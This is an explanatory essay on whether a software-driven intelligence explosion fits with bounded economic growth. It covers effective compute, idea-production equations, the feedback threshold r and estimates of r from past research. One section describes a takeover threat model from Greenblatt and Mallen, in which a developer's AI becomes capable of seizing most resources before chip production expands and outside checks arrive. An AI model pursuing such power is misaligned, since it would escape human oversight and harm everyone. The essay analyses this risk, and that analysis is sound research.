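# The software intelligence explosion and whether it fits with bounded economic growth

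## Basic ideas about AI software, research feedback and economic growth

A software intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing speed-up of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from better AI software alone, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Writers use the term in several ways, from years of progress squeezed into months to a quantity that goes to infinity. Many of them study the idea with equations that economists built for whole economies. In some of those equations, once AI can replace workers, the world economy grows far faster than it ever has. This raises the question of whether AI could improve itself very fast while the economy keeps growing at an ordinary, or at least limited, rate.

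### AI software, compute and effective compute

Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test new ideas. AI software means the algorithms, data, code and training methods that developers can improve without new chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. This difference in speed is one reason to treat software and compute separately.

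Software has no natural unit, so researchers measure software progress by the compute it saves. Suppose a developer filters its training data more carefully, and a model then reaches the same test scores with half the compute. The developer's software is now twice as efficient, so its chips can do what twice as many chips did before. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

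*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives rough estimates of three factors that multiply to give the yearly growth in effective compute. Better chips provide about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, and spending on chips grows about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, a factor of 3. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold rise per year. If the stock of chips stopped changing, the hardware and spending factors would both become 1, leaving only the software factor of 3. A software intelligence explosion would require the software factor to rise, say from 3 in one year to 6 in the next and 15 in the year after.

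The factor of 3 is uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about 10 a year for all of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying software gains by hardware gains also assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may be false. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern network design needed about 6 times less compute than an older one in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Some apparent software progress may therefore depend on having more chips.

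Ten times the effective compute does not necessarily make a system ten times as capable. Genewein and colleagues leave open how effective compute translates into ability. Each equal step in ability might take a tenfold increase in effective compute, or ability might rise in proportion to it.

### The feedback idea and the main brake on it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

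Chan and colleagues describe the present-day version in terms of a workforce, where better AI systems amount to more and faster researchers, who then produce still better systems. They estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

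Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. AI research may run short of inputs that better AI cannot supply, such as data or chips for experiments. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, so that a larger workforce only just keeps up or falls behind.

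Economists sum up that last possibility in the phrase "ideas get harder to find". In a household budget, for example, an unused gym membership takes five minutes to spot, but the next saving of the same size may take an evening with the energy bills. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The industry kept up that pace by adding researchers, and it now needs more than 18 times as many as it did in the early 1970s.

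AI research has also used up easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A laboratory can make each discovery only once. The feedback loop increases research effort, but the remaining ideas take more effort to find. Whether AI progress accelerates with a fixed stock of chips depends on whether research effort grows faster than the effort needed to find new ideas.

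### Levels, growth rates and the shapes of growth

The level of a quantity is how large it is. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it increases in a year. A savings account with £1,000 in it and 3 per cent interest has a level of £1,000 and a growth rate of 3 per cent. If you deposit another £200, the level rises by a fifth, but the account still grows at 3 per cent a year. Similarly, a new technology may raise an economy's output once, over a few years, and leave its long-run growth rate unchanged.

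A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. It grows faster than exponentially when its growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table compares a quantity that doubles every 12 months with one whose doublings each take half as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Size reached | Constant: length of this doubling (months) | Constant: total time (months) | Shrinking: length of this doubling (months) | Shrinking: total time (months) |
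|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 4× | 12 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 3rd | 8× | 12 | 36 | 3 | 21 |
| 4th | 16× | 12 | 48 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 5th | 32× | 12 | 60 | 0.75 | 23.25 |
| 10th | 1,024× | 12 | 120 | 0.02 | 23.98 |

The doubling times 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years and the quantity is infinite at month 24. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and they call growth of this kind hyperbolic. In this example, the quantity after t months is 24 / (24 − t) times its starting size. If each doubling took only a tenth less time than the last, instead of half, the total would still be finite, at 120 months.

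Hyperbolic growth is only one kind of faster-than-exponential growth. For example, a quantity's successive doublings could take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. These doubling times also shrink, but by a smaller and smaller fraction, and their sum has no upper limit. The quantity therefore keeps speeding up forever but is still finite on every date.

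Genewein and colleagues caution that in nature, growth that starts out hyperbolic meets frictions and limits long before the singularity, so the curve becomes S-shaped. They regard the point at which this would happen in AI research as unknown.

### Output and the things that produce it

An economy's output is the value of what it produces in a year, corrected for inflation. If a bakery sells as many loaves as last year at twice the price, its revenue doubles but its output stays the same. Statisticians usually measure a country's output as gross domestic product (GDP), and the sum over all countries is gross world product.

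A production function is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. For the bakery the inputs are bakers, ovens and recipes. For a country, economists speak of labour, capital (machines and buildings) and technology. A common form, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use for one of their calculations, is

Y = B × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L labour, K capital and B the general level of technology. Doubling labour and capital together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 23 per cent, because, as Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains, the same workers soon have their hands full with the machines they already run. Saving and investing in more machines cannot by itself sustain growth in such an economy. Lasting growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

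The exponents 0.7 and 0.3 are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another, with everything else held constant. One per cent more labour gives 0.7 per cent more output, so the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.7. An elasticity can also exceed 1. A round pizza that is one per cent wider has about two per cent more area, so the elasticity of area with respect to width is about 2. When one quantity affects another through a third, the elasticities multiply. If customers pay half a per cent more for each extra per cent of area, one per cent more width raises the price by 2 × 0.5 = 1 per cent.

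The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Butter and margarine have a high σ, since a baker can switch to margarine if butter gets too expensive. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero. The harder cases lie between zero and 1. Consider a translator who spends an hour drafting each page and an hour checking it. A program that drafts ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66, so she finishes 1.8 times as many pages. Even if the program drafted instantly, she would still need an hour to check each page, so her output could at most double. In the standard formula, this arrangement has a σ of 0.5.

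When σ is below 1, the scarce input caps total output, however plentiful the other becomes. The bakery formula has a σ of exactly 1, so its output has no cap. Each doubling of the ovens adds another 23 per cent, though each doubling takes more ovens than the one before. When σ is above 1, the abundant input can replace the scarce one entirely.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies the idea to AI research. If the elasticity of substitution σ between automated researchers and the compute for experiments is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits effective research effort, no matter how many automated researchers a company can run. The same parameter matters for the whole economy, where the scarce input might be human work that AI cannot do.

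### Three cases for economic growth

AI software and economic output are separate quantities with their own growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, allow for an acceleration in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but not at most of the work people pay for, so output does not accelerate. People discussing AI and growth often speak of "the economy taking off" or "growth staying normal" without specifying which of several outcomes they mean, and three of these need to be distinguished.

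In the ordinary growth case, the economy keeps growing at 2 to 3 per cent a year. In a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, and gross world product by about 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, an economy doubles in 23 years. Davidson's "standard story" also includes forecasts of a marked slowdown or a rise to something like 4 per cent.

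The growth rate may also rise but stay below a fixed ceiling, which might be 5, 10 or 50 per cent. Over twenty years, growth of 3 per cent a year makes an economy 1.8 times as large, 10 per cent nearly 7 times, and 30 per cent about 190 times. All of these are bounded growth, which can mean anything from a good decade for the economy to a transformation of daily life.

In the remaining case, growth without limit, the growth rate eventually exceeds any given number, either gradually or on the way to a finite-time singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu model the hyperbolic version by making the yearly addition to output proportional to Y^c, with c greater than 1. Growth is exponential when c equals 1, and follows the shrinking column of the table above when c equals 2. The historical record is one reason to take hyperbolic growth seriously. Davidson reports that world growth first exceeded 0.03 per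 cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. A curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to twelve thousand years of such data reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson does not offer that date as a forecast, and he notes that growth in the richest economies has held steady for over a century.

The next tenfold step in that series would be 30 per cent, the usual threshold for explosive economic growth. Davidson defines this as growth of gross world product above 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double in about two years and eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure but require output in a year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it then climbed back to 90, output would grow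 by 50 per cent in the rebound but remain below its level before the disaster.

An economy's growth rate can pass the threshold and still have a ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3 per cent a year to on the order of 40 per cent, roughly the pace at which computing capacity improves. An economy that settled at 40 per cent would be growing explosively by either definition, but its growth would still be bounded.

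## What people mean by a software intelligence explosion

Broadly, a software intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing speed-up of AI progress that comes from software alone. Such a speed-up could be mild or extreme, brief or lasting, so writers narrow the definition in four ways. Some require a quantity to reach infinity, some require a growth rate that keeps rising, some require a lot of progress in a short time, and some require a particular outcome in the world. These definitions have different implications for the economy, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

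### Infinity by a definite date

Cunningham and colleagues keep the term "intelligence explosion" for the most extreme case, "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time". That is a finite-time singularity, and the equation that usually produces one is

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent p is an elasticity, so one per cent more software raises dA/dt by p per cent. As in the earlier equation for output, growth is exponential when p is 1. When p is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity on a date determined by p and the starting growth rate.

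Few people who write down this equation expect the infinity to occur, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field does. Population forecasting gives a reason for caution. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). Population growth slowed instead, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a United Nations projection that the total will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord still thinks hyperbolic models can be useful. A hyperbola that fits for only a short time may fit across many tenfold increases, and it would be a good model if it predicted them better than an exponential.

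Whether "capabilities" could go to infinity also depends on how they are measured. Suppose an AI system is rated by the average time between its mistakes. If it stops making mistakes, this number becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only reached 100 per cent. Ord points out that a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, resembles the time between mistakes. It is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

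### Acceleration that sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a less extreme possibility, in which AI progress speeds up even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, do not grow. Their test is whether the growth rate of A is higher when A is higher. In terms of elasticities, one per cent more software must raise the pace of gains by more than one per cent.

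Tadepalli gives a stricter definition of a software intelligence explosion. With the number of human researchers and the stock of physical compute held fixed, a 1 per cent increase in AI technology must raise the technology's growth rate by at least some fixed percentage, however advanced the technology becomes. The last condition rules out a temporary rise in the growth rate, as well as a growth rate that climbs towards a ceiling. For example, suppose software grew by 100 per cent in one year, then by 150, 175 and 187.5 per cent in the next three, with growth approaching but never reaching 200 per cent. This would pass the test of Cunningham and colleagues in every year, because the growth rate would always be higher at a higher level of software, but it would not be an explosion under Tadepalli's definition.

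Tadepalli adds that an explosion could also reasonably be defined as technology reaching infinity in finite time, and that the two definitions coincide in his model. This is because, if each extra 1 per cent of technology raises the growth rate by at least 0.1 per cent, every doubling of technology (A) shortens the next doubling by at least about 6 per cent. Doubling times that keep shrinking by a fixed fraction add up to a finite total.

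Cunningham and colleagues also expect accelerations that soon run out, which they call "growth spurts", though they would regard even a temporary acceleration as notable. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, the other would still use as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double.

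### Years of progress in months

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". They call it software-driven when software advances alone produce it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how many years of progress at the recent pace would fit into a single year once AI systems have taken over all of a company's AI research.

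Forethought measures progress by the effective compute used in AI development, which it takes to have grown about tenfold a year. Three years of progress is therefore a thousandfold increase, and ten years is a ten-billionfold increase. It also assumes that software accounted for half of past progress and additional compute for the other half. With chips fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so "three years of progress in one" means six years of software progress, at the past rate, in one year. Someone who counted only software would describe the same event as twice as fast.

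This definition specifies how much progress is made, but not whether its growth is exponential or follows some other curve. Ord gives the example of a simple tenfold speed-up, in which AI research follows the same course it would have taken anyway but makes a decade's worth of progress each year. If progress was exponential before, it remains exponential, at a much higher rate.

Forethought's model also assumes that software efficiency has a limit, so every explosion in the model eventually stops. In the standard equations, software efficiency goes to infinity in finite time whenever r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is above 1. Forethought considers this unrealistic, so it lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency until r is zero at the limit.

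### AI that could take over before chip production expands

The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen define a "software-only singularity" roughly as faster-than-exponential growth driven by AI labour in software research while compute stays fixed. But they often find it more useful to consider whether such growth might let a leading developer build AI capable of taking over before it has used AI to massively expand compute production.

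They use "massive" to mean more than ten times the existing trend. They count an AI as takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25 per cent chance of gaining control of most resources, alone or with human allies, assuming no one else had powerful AI. A commenter on their post objected that the definition depends too heavily on this assumption, because a present-day company might already pass the 25 per cent mark if it could be sure that no rival would ever have powerful AI.

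Greenblatt and Mallen care about chip production because expanding it takes time and involves other people. A developer would need new factories and the cooperation of firms such as ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines. By then governments would clearly see that AI was transforming the economy, and those firms and their governments would have some say in what happened next. A developer that didn't need to expand chip production would face fewer checks.

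They argue that this outcome does not require a software-only singularity. It might be enough for ordinary software progress to be fast, for a developer to buy a large share of the chips that existing factories can make, or for AI to speed up research once, without a feedback loop. A software-only singularity is also not clearly sufficient, since a developer relying on it might reach takeover-capable AI later than a competitor that was also expanding its supply of chips.

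### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = k × A^p, growth is either no faster than exponential or it ends in a singularity. There is nothing in between. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces A^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so that

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth eventually overtakes every exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. A singularity requires something more. The time A takes to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

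t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the sum is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. If the sum has no upper limit, A never gets there.

Ord's main example of growth between an exponential and a singularity is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit as A grows. But the time needed to reach a level A rises with log(log A), which also has no upper limit, though it increases extremely slowly.

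Under this equation, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Suppose the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 10. A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three, and 10 million billion after four. The yearly growth factor rises from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. This growth is extremely fast, but A is finite on every date.

The table lists some of the growth classes that Ord works out, leaving out constants.

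| Gain per unit of time, f(A) | Approximate path of A over time | Faster than exponential? | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | t | No | No |
| √A | t² | No | No |
| A | e^t | No | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | Yes | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes | Yes |

A log A growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total rose, for example by picking up ideas from the others. Each researcher would contribute an amount proportional to log A, so the total gain would be proportional to A log A. Ord admits that this kind of growth occupies a narrow range in continuous equations, and that even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of that range.

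The example also meets only one of the two versions of self-sustaining acceleration. With A log A, one per cent more software always raises the pace of gains by more than one per cent, as Cunningham and colleagues require. But the excess shrinks towards zero as A grows, so the example doesn't meet Tadepalli's definition.

If A is meant to measure intelligence, which has no agreed unit, whether AI progress is "accelerating" can also depend on the choice of scale, even when everyone agrees about what the systems can do. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Similarly, someone who recorded log A instead of A would see the A log A path as ordinary exponential growth, with a constant growth rate. A singularity would appear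 on either scale, because if A goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

### How long one round takes

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice a system helps to design its successor, the company trains and tests the successor, and only then can the successor start on the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the volume also rises in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is too short for most people to notice, but the steps in AI research may last months.

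If the generation time is fixed, there can be no singularity, however large the gains in each round, because only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose every round takes 12 months, and successive rounds bring one, two, four and eight doublings of software efficiency. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. In the earlier table, efficiency doubled only once at each of these speeds and reached infinity at month 24. Here there are twice as many doublings at each new speed, so every stage still takes 12 months. After four years, efficiency has doubled 15 times, to about 33,000 times its starting level.

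A singularity requires rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This happens if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the nth round takes 12/n months. The size of the gains matters much less, as long as they add up to an unlimited total. Ord gives two examples. In one, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first and multiplies A by 2^A, yet no singularity occurs. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A, but A still reaches infinity, in about a hundred years if the first round lasts one year.

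Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which software improvements start to help research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents the singularity, even when discoveries arrive at random times. If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by roughly r during each delay.

The length of a round also affects ordinary exponential growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Some of these appeared only after a delay, so the reaction doubled every two minutes and the physicists could control it. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

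Chan and colleagues say that large training runs can take three months or more, though AI developers could shorten the loop by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to reach a given ability with less training. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, take only seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

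He sketches what might happen instead. Progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds are about as short as they can be, progress settles into a new and much faster exponential, and it eventually levels off as the software approaches some limit. Growth is faster than exponential only while the growth rate is climbing, and an observer during that period could not tell from the data that progress would later level off. If software grew by 10 per cent in one month, then 20 and then 30, and the growth rate kept rising by 10 points a month, A would be finite on every date, though many people would read the first three months as a curve heading for infinity.

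### More AI labour or more intelligence

In most of these models A stands for efficiency, so if A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each as able as before. Ord objects that a model like this "isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion at all", because it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He suggests treating it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was the better investment. But he thinks modelling the growth of intelligence itself remains largely undone.

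Tadepalli has a related complaint. If only the total amount of labour matters, then some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, a company would eventually have vast numbers of AI researchers waiting for a few people to finish the remaining tasks. The same chips would be spread over more and more tasks if only capability improved, leaving less AI labour for each.

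In practice, an increase in effective compute would probably make AI systems more numerous, faster and more capable. Forethought quotes a rough estimate by Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many copies, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. By that estimate, a company that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, would end up with 30 million systems, each well beyond any human expert in ability and thinking at 120 times human speed.

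The distinction also matters for the economy, because more copies can do more of the work that AI already does well but may not help with work that it does badly. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Even with unlimited effective compute, current methods might not produce a system that is good at tasks with no clear way to score the result, so AI could remain worse than people at some kinds of work.

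### One kind of explosion without another

A singularity can take decades to arrive. In an illustration by Li and colleagues, p is 1.39 and software starts out doubling about every 4.5 months, so it reaches infinity in less than 17 months. If p is 1.01 and the starting pace is the same, the singularity is 54 years away. The pace of progress would not triple until year 36, by which time software would have improved by a factor of about 10^47. Forethought's most generous guess is that software could improve by a factor of 10^16 after AI takes over AI research. Software would reach that limit after nearly 17 years, when progress was only about 45 per cent faster than at the start. On paper this is an intelligence explosion if the term means reaching infinity in finite time, but progress would never have been fast enough to fit years of it into months.

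Li and colleagues prove that if a forecaster is unsure of p and considers values just above 1 possible, the average waiting time for a singularity is infinite. This holds even if the forecaster is certain that p is above 1, and therefore that a singularity will happen.

If software became a thousand times as efficient within a year and then stopped improving, that would be three years of AI progress in one by Forethought's estimate, so it would count as an explosion in the sense of compressed progress. It would not involve a singularity or a lasting acceleration. The resulting AI might or might not be capable of taking over.

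Years of software progress could be compressed into months even if progress steadily slowed after an initial jump in speed. At the recent pace that Forethought assumes, a thousandfold gain from software alone would take six years, or ten doublings of 7.2 months each. If automated research made progress ten times as fast at first, the first doubling would take about three weeks. Even if each later doubling took 5 per cent longer than the one before, software would improve a thousandfold in about nine months.

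### An intelligence explosion and an economic speed-up

None of these definitions requires the economy to grow faster. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup". His example of a speed-up was a model by Robin Hanson, in which computers can run copies of human minds and the world economy doubles every few months. Yudkowsky found that startling, but pointed out that the model contains no mind smarter than any existing human, so it cannot be used to tell whether such a mind would invent still smarter ones.

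He set out three scenarios, which depend on how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. In an "intelligence fizzle" the gains are so small that life goes on mostly as before. In an "intelligence combustion" AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises smoothly, perhaps until output takes between a month and a year to double. In an "intelligence explosion" a single system improves itself very quickly by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers, without waiting for anyone to build chip factories. A combustion shows up first as economic growth, whereas in an explosion the system may be far beyond human ability before the economy has had time to react.

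Thorstad, who argues against the idea, makes a similar distinction. He describes a singularity hypothesis as having three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will cause a radical break in human history. The quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems. He separates this hypothesis from "weaker economic claims", which he considers highly contentious but worth serious consideration. As an example of the growth he doubts, he cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

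One reply to Thorstad is that the two subjects are hard to separate, because economists regard new technology as the main source of long-run growth. On this view, if AI research took off, output would surely follow. But this is a prediction about the effects of an intelligence explosion, and it may be wrong. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, acknowledge that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run scientific experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations.

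If economic growth rises from 3 per cent a year to 10 and stays there, it has accelerated but is still bounded. Evidence that AI could raise economic growth severalfold therefore does not by itself show that growth would keep accelerating.

If the growth of the world economy peaked at 25 per cent a year, just under the usual threshold for explosive growth, output would double about every three years. Some people would say that no singularity had happened, because at that pace technology could take decades or even centuries to approach its limits. Others would use the word for any change that large. Whether the word applies settles very little about software, because AI might have improved a thousandfold in a single year and levelled off well before economic growth peaked. The events that mattered most for the control of AI might also have happened by then.

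In the table below, a definition says something about output only if output is part of the definition.

| Meaning | Does it require an unbounded growth rate of software? | Does it say anything about output? |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time (Cunningham and colleagues) | Yes, if capability is measured by software efficiency. On some other scales, infinity may only mean a perfect score. | No |
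| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | No. The growth rate must rise with the level of software, but it may approach a ceiling. | No |
| Self-sustaining acceleration at a lasting proportional rate (Tadepalli) | Yes | No |
| Years of AI progress in months (Chan and colleagues, Forethought) | No. Progress may stop, or slow down throughout. | No |
| Takeover-capable AI before a massive expansion of compute production (Greenblatt and Mallen) | No | Only indirectly. AI must not yet have built, or earned enough to pay for, an expansion of chip production to more than ten times its trend. |
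| Economic singularity | No. The definition does not mention software. | Yes. The growth of output itself must keep accelerating. |

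## When software progress speeds itself up, and how strong the loop looks today

With a fixed stock of chips, AI progress speeds up only if automated research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example of a lab whose chips can initially run one AI researcher. The researcher produces one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

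Suppose one researcher starts alone, each researcher writes one paper a month, and the number of researchers doubles each time software doubles in efficiency. The first doubling takes two papers, and so two months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes two researchers three months to write six papers, and the third takes four researchers four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and any number of doublings would fit within eight months. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is a factor of two, at which every doubling takes the same time.

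### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Ten people looking for the same lost key will sometimes search the same drawer, so λ is usually below 1, and twice as many researchers make progress less than twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

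growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same, software that is four times as good improves at half the percentage rate. Companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring. The growth rate stays constant as long as L^λ rises as fast as A^β.

Once AI can do all the research, better software takes the place of hiring. Labour is then proportional to software: L = c × A, where c depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

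dA/dt = δ × c^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier equation dA/dt = k × A^p, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1, which means that λ must be larger than β. Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio:

r = λ/β > 1

This is the r from the previous section. If r is 1.2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software 2^1.2 = 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many researchers, which is more than enough to keep up the pace. If r is 0.8, software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows.

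The exponents also determine how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, because each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this factor is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, so an infinite series of doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first doubling. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that β is 0.5.

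| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until software is 1,000 times as efficient | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| Months until a million times | 11 | 20 | 42 |
| Months until a billion times | 13 | 30 | 98 |
| Months until infinity | 15 | never | never |

The three cases end very differently but look similar at first. The first thousandfold gain takes less than twice as long with r at 0.8 as with r at 1.2. Forethought gives a similar example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r at 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These examples set λ to 1, which leaves out the effect of duplicated work. With a lower λ, doubling times change more gradually for the same r.

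### Estimates of r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research labour must equal β times the growth rate of software efficiency. So r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour.

The roughest estimate in Forethought's paper concerns computer algorithms in general. For problems with large datasets, the efficiency of a typical class of algorithms has risen by 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. The paper recommends particular caution about this figure, since most programmers do not work on improving algorithms.

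Epoch AI has made more careful estimates for several fields. In image recognition, the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Comparing this with the number of researchers in the field gives an r of about 1.4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published later estimates for language models and image recognition in a 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

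| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Epoch AI, in Tadepalli |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
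| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |

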